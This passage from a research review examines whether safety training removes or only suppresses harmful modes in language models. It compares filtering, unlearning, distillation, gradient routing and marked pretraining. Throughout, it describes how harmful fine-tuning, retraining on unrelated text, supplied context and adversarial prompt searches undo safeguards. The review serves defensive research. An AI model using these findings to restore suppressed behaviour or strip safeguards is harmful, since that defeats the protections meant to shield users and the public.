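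The preference data may also contribute. Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the features distinguishing preferred responses are often concentrated in the early tokens. A reward learned from such data may depend mostly on the opening of a response, even when raters read the whole thing.

The later tokens do change somewhat. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured a divergence of about 1.8 nats at the start of Llama 3.1 8B's replies and about 0.5 nats per token later on, which adds up to about 50 nats over 100 tokens. But many of the tokens that the base model still favored were punctuation and formatting, so part of the divergence may reflect style rather than safety. A developer should therefore measure harmful continuations directly instead of inferring safety from the divergence.

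### Extending the effect further into the reply

Qi and colleagues added training examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. This increased the divergence from the base model at later tokens and often made the model more robust. Such examples address both explanations, because they reward recovery and the base model assigns low probability to a refusal at that point.

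Young derives a similar remedy. He adds a penalty whenever the model fails to produce a recovery token, such as "Sorry", after a harmful beginning. Once the opening has settled the harm score, the optimum at position t satisfies

log-odds of recovery = base model's log-odds + μγᵗ⁻¹,

where μ is the strength of the penalty and γ, which is at most 1, reduces it at later positions. This is the odds rule applied to each token. If the base model recovers 1% of the time and μ is 5, the optimal rate is 60% when γ = 1. With γ = 0.95, the rate at position 50 is only 1.5%, so even a slight discount can make the training shallow again. A recovery token also doesn't guarantee that the rest of the reply is safe.

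*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a deeper effect from a staged version of DPO. Averaged over 200 unsafe responses, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as much in total as standard DPO in each of three models. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale. The models were also more robust when replies began with harmful text.

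Bach and colleagues first penalized, during generation, tokens that the base model favors more than the aligned model does. This reduced harmful continuations in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 47.5% to 0.2%. The penalty also raised the divergence from the base model to 6–10 nats per token, far above its usual level. Scores on most general benchmarks changed by only one or two points, so the large control cost did not come with a large loss of ability. The researchers then built a similar penalty into training, which reduced the success rate of attacks by 48–98%.

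Developers can also reward more than the final answer when a model writes out its reasoning first. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores whether the reasoning assesses the request's safety, whether any part of the response is harmful, whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and whether the answer is useful. Young's account predicts that these rewards will change later tokens too, because the opening alone no longer determines the score. Comparing the trained model with its starting checkpoint token by token would test that prediction.

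These results show that training can change a model's behavior well beyond the opening of a response. They also weaken a key assumption of Wolf and colleagues' theorem, since harmful text doesn't build on itself when the model recovers from it. But a model that recovers reliably may still be easy to retrain.

### Measuring the cost of restoring the behavior

Further fine-tuning can quickly undo safety training. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on harmful examples, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. The fine-tuning again changed the first few tokens most.

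That speed suggests suppression but doesn't prove it, since a model that never had the behavior might also learn it quickly. The test needs a control, ideally a similar model whose pretraining data lacked the behavior. If the treated model needs 100 examples to reach a given rate of harm and the control needs 10,000, most of the behavior was still there. If both need about 10,000, the treated model passes the test.

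The retraining should include supervised examples, which show the model the behavior directly. With reinforcement learning alone, a short run may never sample a very rare mode, so the test can be too easy to pass.

Several researchers have asked whether models have a general tendency to return to their pretrained behavior. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call such a tendency elasticity. They divide it into resistance, which makes a pretrained model hard to change, and rebound, which makes an aligned model return quickly to its pretrained behavior when further training pushes it that way.

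In their theoretical argument, Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits. They ask what happens when a little new data is added to a model that compresses a large pretraining dataset and a small alignment dataset together. Under their assumptions, the fit to each old dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to its size. If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens on the order of 10,000 times as fast. They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring more.

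The result depends on how the paper assumes probability is spread over responses, which Ji and colleagues name as the theory's main limitation. If no response could appear in more than one dataset, adding new data would lengthen the code for every old response by the same amount, and the difference in rates would vanish. The theorem also assumes that the model learns all the data together. In practice, alignment comes after pretraining, and the latest data can have far more influence than their volume suggests. If they didn't, alignment data that made up one part in 10,000 would hardly change a model.

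To test resistance, researchers saved three checkpoints during supervised fine-tuning, then trained later checkpoints on the outputs of earlier ones and earlier checkpoints on the outputs of later ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier outputs gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets, with differences from 0.0002 to about 0.1. But the earlier checkpoints' outputs may have been easier to predict, so the lower loss doesn't by itself show a pull toward pretraining.

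The rebound experiment is more persuasive. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training were safer before the unsafe training but ended up less safe after it. The same reversal occurred with positive and negative film reviews. Safety fell quickly at first and then leveled off. The models could have leveled off because they had learned the unsafe data, but that doesn't explain why the safest models ended up the least safe. The initial drop was also faster in models with more pretraining and in larger models (the sizes compared were 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters).

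Later work disputes that the pull is toward pretraining. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive how one step of supervised training changes S, the probability of an aligned reply. One part of the change comes from the training data. The other part depends on the model's current probabilities, and in the simplest case it is proportional to

(1−S) c₋ − S c₊.

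Here c₊ and c₋ measure how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities are, given that the reply will turn out aligned (c₊) or misaligned (c₋). Each is the sum of the squared probabilities, so it is close to 1 when one token dominates. If c₊ and c₋ are equal, the expression is negative when S is above one half and positive when S is below it. A strongly misaligned model should therefore rebound toward alignment, just as a strongly aligned one rebounds away from it. The expression contains no term for the pretrained model.

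The expression also implies that stock refusals are fragile. With S = 0.9 and both concentrations at 0.1, it equals −0.08. If the aligned replies nearly all use the same words, raising c₊ to 0.5, it falls to −0.44. This could help explain the reversal that Ji and colleagues found, if more safe training had made the models' safe replies more uniform. The derivation covers only small training steps and assumes that the way examples influence one another stays fairly stable during training.

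Other evidence is also mixed. Tice and colleagues found no rebound in their models pretrained on different text about AI. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found partial support for rebound. They fine-tuned aligned Llama and Qwen models on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen by how large a gradient each one produced. After training on the examples with the largest gradients, Llama's divergence from its pretrained version was 0.51, and attacks succeeded 15.1% of the time. After training on those with moderate gradients, the divergence was 0.68 and attacks succeeded 4.9% of the time, compared with 3.2% before the training. Qwen showed the same pattern.

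But many of the large-gradient examples called for very short answers, which differ from an aligned model's usual style, so the movement toward the pretrained model may partly reflect that change of format. The gradients of these examples also pointed only slightly more toward the pretrained parameters, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.41 in parts of the last layer and no effect in the middle layers.

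Huang, Chen and Dong also found that models relearn alignment faster than they first learned it, even after later training has weakened it. This held for safety, emergent misalignment and text sentiment. The earlier finding that about 200 good examples could repair a model with emergent misalignment therefore suggests that the original alignment had left traces, but not that the harmful persona is gone. To find out, a developer would train the repaired model on bad advice again and compare it with a model that had never received such training. If misalignment appeared sooner in the repaired model, the repair had only made the persona rare.

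### Looking for what remains inside the model

Retraining tests take a lot of compute, and they show that a behavior comes back but not what kept it available. Studies of a model's internal activity examine this directly. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee et al., 2024) traces what happened to toxic language in GPT-2 during training with DPO. The components that promote toxic words barely changed, but the model learned small shifts in its internal activity that kept them from becoming active. DPO had therefore made the toxic mode rare without removing it. This evidence is detailed, but it covers only one small model and one behavior.

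Much larger studies show that a model can become less likely to refuse harmful requests while information about harmfulness remains decodable from its internal activity. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Although the training data were harmless, such as general instructions and math problems, 84 of the versions complied with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points more often than before fine-tuning.

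The researchers tested whether these models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In each original chat model, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate the two kinds of request. They then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. When the probe read the activity at the end of the request, it still worked almost perfectly in all 138, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

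The difference appeared just before the answer began, where the versions with weaker refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87% for the others. The more a model's compliance had risen, the less separation remained (rank correlation −0.87). Part of the loss was general, because a probe for request length also got worse at that point, but its decline tracked the loss of refusals much less closely.

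So the fine-tuned models had kept the information that a request was harmful, but many acted on it less. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found a related pattern, in which internal signs of harmfulness became clearer as a harmful reply went on. A model can therefore continue a harmful text even though its internal activity marks it as harmful.

These results are a reason not to rely on a probe alone to test for removal. A safe model needs to represent harmfulness to refuse, so finding that representation doesn't show that a harmful mode survives. As Cao and colleagues point out, a successful probe shows what information the internal states carry, which may differ from what the model uses. A failed probe is only weak evidence of removal, because the information may be in a form the probe can't detect.

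Experiments that change a model's internal activity are more informative, because they show whether what remains of a harmful mode can still produce the behavior. Sharma and Trivedi (2026) found in *Representational Inertia* that fine-tuned models can generally still process internal representations from the models they came from, and tend to behave like those earlier models when they do.

Such an experiment also needs a control model that never had the harmful behavior, because a strong enough intervention might create the behavior instead of reviving it. If the intervention produces the behavior just as easily in the control, the result is no evidence that the mode survived. If it works only in the treated model, training left a usable mechanism for the behavior in place, however rare the behavior has become in ordinary use.

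## Removing a mode by changing the default

Fine-tuning multiplies a mode's odds under the default, so a developer can make a harmful mode rarer by lowering those odds or by widening the reward gap. At a fixed gap and β, cutting the base odds tenfold cuts the fine-tuned odds tenfold, the same effect as widening the gap by β log 10, or 0.23 at β = 0.1. In the earlier example, a gap of 1.3 reduced a 30% mode to one reply in a million. With a tenth of the base odds, the same gap would reduce it to one in ten million.

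A mode with zero base probability stays at zero whatever the reward. Under a KL cost, only changing the default can reduce a mode's probability to exactly zero, although some other control costs allow this through reward alone. In practice, even a newly trained language model will give the mode some tiny probability.

A mode that has only been made rare is also easy to restore. At β = 0.1, someone who fine-tunes the model with a reward for harm needs only 0.23 more reward to offset each tenfold cut in the mode's default probability. In practice, the difficulty depends on the model's parameters, which the formula leaves out, and it can differ greatly between methods that produce almost the same default.

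### Filtering the pretraining data

The most direct way to change a default is to train a new model without the unwanted text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning facts related to biological weapons. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of them. Their stricter filter discarded every match, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In the last stage of training, a weaker version used a classifier to keep documents that only looked relevant.

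They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. They then tested the models on a public multiple-choice test of biology knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that never shows the options side by side. The filtered models scored at about chance on this version, while their general knowledge and common sense did not measurably decline.

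O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about the subject, over 10,000 steps, and the models still resisted learning it. Safeguards that other researchers added after pretraining usually failed within a few hundred steps. The attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, so a determined attacker could train for longer. They suggest that good training data may be harder to obtain than compute, since the dataset they used and its companion tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

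The filtering classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training. But a developer who already has a finished model must pretrain a new one to use this method, and the stricter filter also discards a good deal of harmless biology text.

A filter that removes 90% of the relevant documents may not lower the base odds tenfold. The formula uses the odds for a particular prompt, and on a prompt about the filtered subject, the model still draws on the relevant documents that remain. The earlier poisoning experiments showed that even very rare text can dominate the replies to a particular prompt.

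### Missing knowledge and changed dispositions

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well. A filtered model that can search the web could therefore find and use the information that was removed from its training data.

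Circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its internal activity on harmful text, stopped models from using the abstracts. Combining it with filtering gave better protection against several other attacks. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts.

Removing every description of a harmful act from the training data may also fail if the model can compose the act from harmless skills. A model that can imitate a bank's letters and write a polite request for information can write a fraudulent letter, even if it never saw one in training. In the formula, a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If an act takes five ordinary steps, each with probability 0.2, its base probability is about one in 3,000. If training at β = 0.1 happened to give that act a reward 1 higher than every other response,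 it would make up 88% of responses.

Filtering pretraining data has worked less well for dispositions than for facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had pretrained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content. Some of these models were no more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than unfiltered ones, and a prompt containing a few harmful examples could still elicit the behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference depends on how much specialized knowledge a behavior requires. Precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a model can be rude or try to help with a harmful request without any such knowledge.

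This is a hypothesis, and the experiments behind it differ in their models, data and attacks. But it is consistent with the probabilities involved. Removing the few documents that contain a fact leaves that fact with a low probability, whereas a disposition such as agreeing to requests has support throughout the data.

### The case for keeping some bad data

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) present the strongest counterexample to filtering in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text. For some models, they added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content, making up as much as a quarter of the data. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic and scored the results from 0 to 100 with an automatic classifier.

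| Training after pretraining | Toxicity with clean data | Toxicity with 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Adding the toxic posts made the base model more toxic but the model trained with DPO much less toxic. Treating the scores as rates allows a rough comparison with the odds rule. From the base model to the end of DPO, the log-odds of toxicity fell by 0.11 with clean data and by 0.95 with the added posts. If the log-odds had fallen by only 0.11 with the added posts, that model's final score would have been 47. The same reversal appeared earlier in one of the models pretrained on misaligned examples of AI behavior.

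Li and colleagues explain the result by how the network represents toxicity. A network has to represent more concepts than its internal activity has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They measured a concept's overlap, which they call entanglement, as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other concept's. In a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, features that were rare in the data overlapped most with the others, and their overlap fell sharply as their share of the data grew.

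The researchers could not measure the overlap directly in the larger models, but they found related evidence. When pretraining had included the 4chan posts, probes of the models' internal activity detected toxic text slightly more accurately, and more of the models' components specialized in detecting it.

The formula leaves out overlap between representations. In a real network, an update that makes toxic replies less likely also affects replies whose representations overlap with theirs. If toxicity overlaps with many harmless concepts, suppressing it causes more unwanted change elsewhere, and training may stop far from the optimum. A model that represents toxicity more distinctly can get closer to the optimum, even if it starts out more likely to give toxic replies.

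Steering, which adds a fixed direction to the model's internal activity as it writes, tests this explanation more directly. Weak steering away from toxicity brought the toxicity score to 36.3 in the clean model and 16.3 in the model trained on 10% 4chan posts, with almost the same loss on ordinary text (2.63 and 2.65). Strong steering lowered the second model's score to 2.6 but raised its loss on ordinary text to 3.23.

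The benefit has limits. Under steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan posts made up about 10% of the training data, and it rose at higher proportions. Without steering, an automated search for adversarial prompts succeeded against both models at least 80% of the time. Strong steering reduced the success rate to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the model trained on 4chan posts. These tests measured only how easily developers can turn toxicity down. An attacker might find a distinct direction just as easy to turn back up, and testing this would require retraining both models toward toxicity.

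The case for keeping bad data is therefore strongest for behavior that a model has to recognize in order to avoid. It is much weaker for specialized facts, because a model can decline to help someone make a pathogen more dangerous without knowing how to do it.

### Marking bad text instead of deleting it

A developer can also keep the bad text and teach the model to treat it as a separate kind of text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) automatically scored each sentence of their pretraining data and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned to predict both kinds of text, and the researchers began with the good marker when they used it.

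They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. The average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after pretraining with markers. If these scores were rates, the odds of toxic text would be about 13 times lower with markers, which is equivalent to increasing the reward gap by 0.26 at β = 0.1. The method largely preserved the models' performance on language tasks, and the main extra work was scoring the data.

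Adding markers from the start of pretraining worked better than adding them halfway through. On a test for leaks of personal information, the model with markers throughout scored 0.0013, while the model with markers only in the second half scored 0.0018. The models with markers throughout were also more robust when another language model searched for prompts that would make them misbehave, but their scores kept getting worse over ten rounds of searching, with no sign of leveling off.

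Korbak and colleagues also exponentially reweighted the pretraining data, multiplying each sentence's contribution to training by exp(reward/β). This reduced bad text only slightly and noticeably harmed the models' general ability. Markers worked better because they let the model learn from bad text without imitating it by default. However, the bad mode stays in the model by design, and prompting with the bad marker would bring it back.

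Later projects changed where the markers go. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) adds a warning marker only to unsafe passages, at random positions, and then steers generation away from continuations likely to produce the marker. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) inserts safety labels and short reflections at regular intervals.

The rest of the text can outweigh a marker placed in it. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary model's prediction as an average over possible kinds of text, weighted by how strongly the context suggests each kind. Whoever writes the context can therefore shift the weights, as in the earlier theorem about harmful prompts.

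To prevent this, Castillo and colleagues built a 3-billion-parameter model that receives its labels through a separate channel, which the text cannot alter. It uses 844 labels for features of the upcoming text, so developers don't have to decide before pretraining which few values to control. The model kept following its labels under adversarial inputs that defeated other steering methods on comparable open models. But if nobody sets the labels, the model predicts them from the text so far, and that text can steer it again. The attacks also changed only the model's inputs, whereas an attacker with the weights could retrain it.

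### Unlearning and what stays in the weights

Unlearning methods train a finished model to lose a particular ability while keeping the rest. They need few labeled examples and no new pretraining run. Deeb and Roger asked in 2024 whether such methods remove information from a model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues cite that work as one of several studies in which a few hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer undid a safeguard.

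Retraining a model on the forbidden subject might teach it the facts again, so retraining on unrelated text is a better test of whether it still has them. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on general encyclopedia articles, the models protected by circuit breaking could soon answer the biology questions again. The articles had not taught them the answers, so the information must have remained in the weights. The filtered models' scores did not change.

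An unlearned model can nearly match the outputs of a model that never saw the unwanted data and still relearn that data much faster. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and an otherwise identical "oracle" on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the KL divergence was close to zero. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the oracle learned it. The same happened with models that had learned multiplication and division as well as addition and subtraction.

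This seriously limits what the formula can predict. Two models with the same output probabilities have the same optimum for any reward and β, yet one can return to its old behavior much sooner than the other. This is probably because copying the outputs left much of the machinery for Korean in place. A small average divergence can also hide differences in rare outputs, but that explanation is less likely because the researchers had matched the models on Korean text too, where such differences should have been easiest to see.

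### Distilling a suppressed model into a new one

Lee and colleagues then trained a randomly initialized network to copy the same oracle. The new network relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. A new network has no existing mechanisms to keep, and it learns only what the teacher's outputs contain.

Developers rarely have an oracle, so the researchers next used models unlearned by three ordinary methods as teachers. One method lowered the probability of the unwanted text, one made the model's predictions on it as uncertain as possible, and one disrupted the model's internal activity while it processed such text. For all three, distilling the unlearned model into a new network made the unwanted skill slower to relearn. Some of the new networks were nearly as resistant to relearning as one trained on filtered data.

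Distillation copies the teacher's output probabilities, including any errors in them. On arithmetic, the method that disrupted internal activity left the model with 62% accuracy on the wanted skills and 6.8% on the unwanted ones, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best method. Using this weaker model as the teacher made distillation less helpful. A developer should therefore check that a mode is rare in the teacher before relying on distillation to make the change durable.

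Because training a new network requires a lot of computation, Lee and colleagues only partly damaged the unlearned model, by shrinking its parameters and adding random noise, and then trained it to recover the teacher's behavior. More damage made the unwanted skill harder to restore but took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the resulting model was as robust as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, but required only 60–80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

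The method worked less well on Gemma 2 2B, a real pretrained model. It slowed the relearning of knowledge related to biological weapons and cyberattacks, but scores on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average. The researchers suspect they repaired the model too briefly, using text equal to only 0.015% of its original training data. Companies that already distill large models into smaller ones could add an unlearning step first at little extra cost.

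### Confining knowledge to parameters that can be deleted

Another approach lets a model learn the unwanted material but controls where the model stores it. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the idea of directing updates from chosen training examples to chosen parts of a network, so that developers can later delete those parts.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) applied a revised version to biology. The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the text. These articles could update only the reserved parameters. On a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved parameters off so the model learned to work without them. After training, they set those parameters to zero.

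They then fine-tuned several models on a mixture that was half biology, and counted the steps before each one predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model did:

| How the researchers removed biology | Steps to relearn it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after pretraining | 50 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 |
| Deleting the reserved parameters | 350 |

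Deletion was thus about as durable as strict filtering, and the model kept more of its knowledge of medicine and chemistry. It needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance. With equal computation, its general performance was slightly weaker, which may account for part of the durability. When Shilov and colleagues compared models of equal general ability, deletion's advantage over the weaker filter disappeared late in fine-tuning.

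Deletion's main advantage is that it tolerates labeling mistakes. In a test with English and Spanish stories, the researchers left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. Filtering out only the labeled Spanish would have let the model learn from all 144 million. The reserved parameters already handled Spanish, so even unlabeled Spanish mostly updated them. Less of it leaked into the rest of the model when models were larger, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

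Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each restricted subject its own removable module. A company could then offer virology knowledge to a trusted laboratory and switch it off for everyone else. One training run produced five versions of a model, at a fifth of the cost of training five models on filtered data. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering, and larger models lost more of the restricted ability.

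Even after perfect filtering, a model keeps whatever it can infer from related text. Roland and colleagues measured this as the share of an ordinary training run that would give the same performance on the removed subject. For one topic in a collection of children's stories, that share was 65% after filtering and 61% after removing the module, presumably because stories on other topics teach most of the same language. Their retraining test was also mild, using about half a million tokens in the larger experiments, compared with 305 million in the test of filtered models. They expect a stronger attack to recover part of the ability.

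Researchers have begun to extend the approach. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) concerns moving hazardous knowledge into removable parts of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies routing to behavior instead of knowledge, directing unintended behavior into adapters, which are small networks attached to a frozen pretrained model. Deleting an adapter can undo what reinforcement learning added to it but cannot remove a disposition the pretrained model already had.

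### Using a safer prompt for the reference

The easiest way to change the default is to keep the base model and change its prompt. Normally, the penalty pulls the new model toward the reference model's reply to the same harmful request. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) proposed giving the reference model a safer prompt x_s instead of the harmful prompt x. In their experiments, x_s was the same request preceded by a sentence asking for a reply that meets ethical standards.

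The optimum becomes

π∗(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x_s) exp( r(y)/β ).

This is the same as keeping the original reference and adding a bonus of

β log( π₀(y|x_s) / π₀(y|x) )

to the reward for each reply. Replies that the safety sentence makes more likely gain reward, and those it makes less likely lose it. In the earlier refusal example, fine-tuning reduced harmful replies from 73% to 4.7%. If the safety sentence reduced the base rate to 20%, fine-tuning with the same reward and β would reduce it to about 0.5%.

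The measured gains were more modest. Su and colleagues trained two versions of a model with DPO, with and without the safer reference, and attacked both with 11 methods. With the safer reference, the attacks' average success rate fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on one set of harmful requests and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another. The general helpfulness score was 6.6 with the safer reference and 6.8 without it. Training took no extra computation, but the researchers had to identify the harmful prompts first. Using the safety sentence on every prompt made the model less safe.

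This method changes only the training target. The model still starts from the same parameters, so there is little reason to expect its harmful modes to be harder to restore than after ordinary fine-tuning. The experiments tested attacks through prompts, which cannot show whether those modes are harder to restore.

### What each method has achieved

So far, the evidence that any of these methods makes a mode hard to restore comes mainly from studies of knowledge and skills, such as biology or Korean, and much less from studies of dispositions.

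| Method | Kind of removal shown | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering pretraining data | Missing knowledge that is costly to restore by training | The model can use the facts if a prompt supplies them; results for dispositions are mixed |
| Keeping some toxic data, then using DPO or steering | Toxicity that is rarer on test prompts | Nobody has shown that it is costly to restore |
| Marking bad text during pretraining | Bad text that is rarer on ordinary and adversarial prompts | The model keeps the bad mode by design |
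| Unlearning alone | Poor performance on tests of the unwanted knowledge | A little fine-tuning restores it, sometimes even on unrelated text |
| Unlearning, then distilling into a new network | Missing skills that are costly to restore, in small models | Expensive, and it depends on a good teacher |
| Deleting reserved parameters | Missing knowledge about as costly to restore as after filtering | The strongest retraining tests used small models |
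| Using a safer reference prompt | Harmful replies that are somewhat rarer under attack | The training starts from the same parameters, and its durability is unknown |
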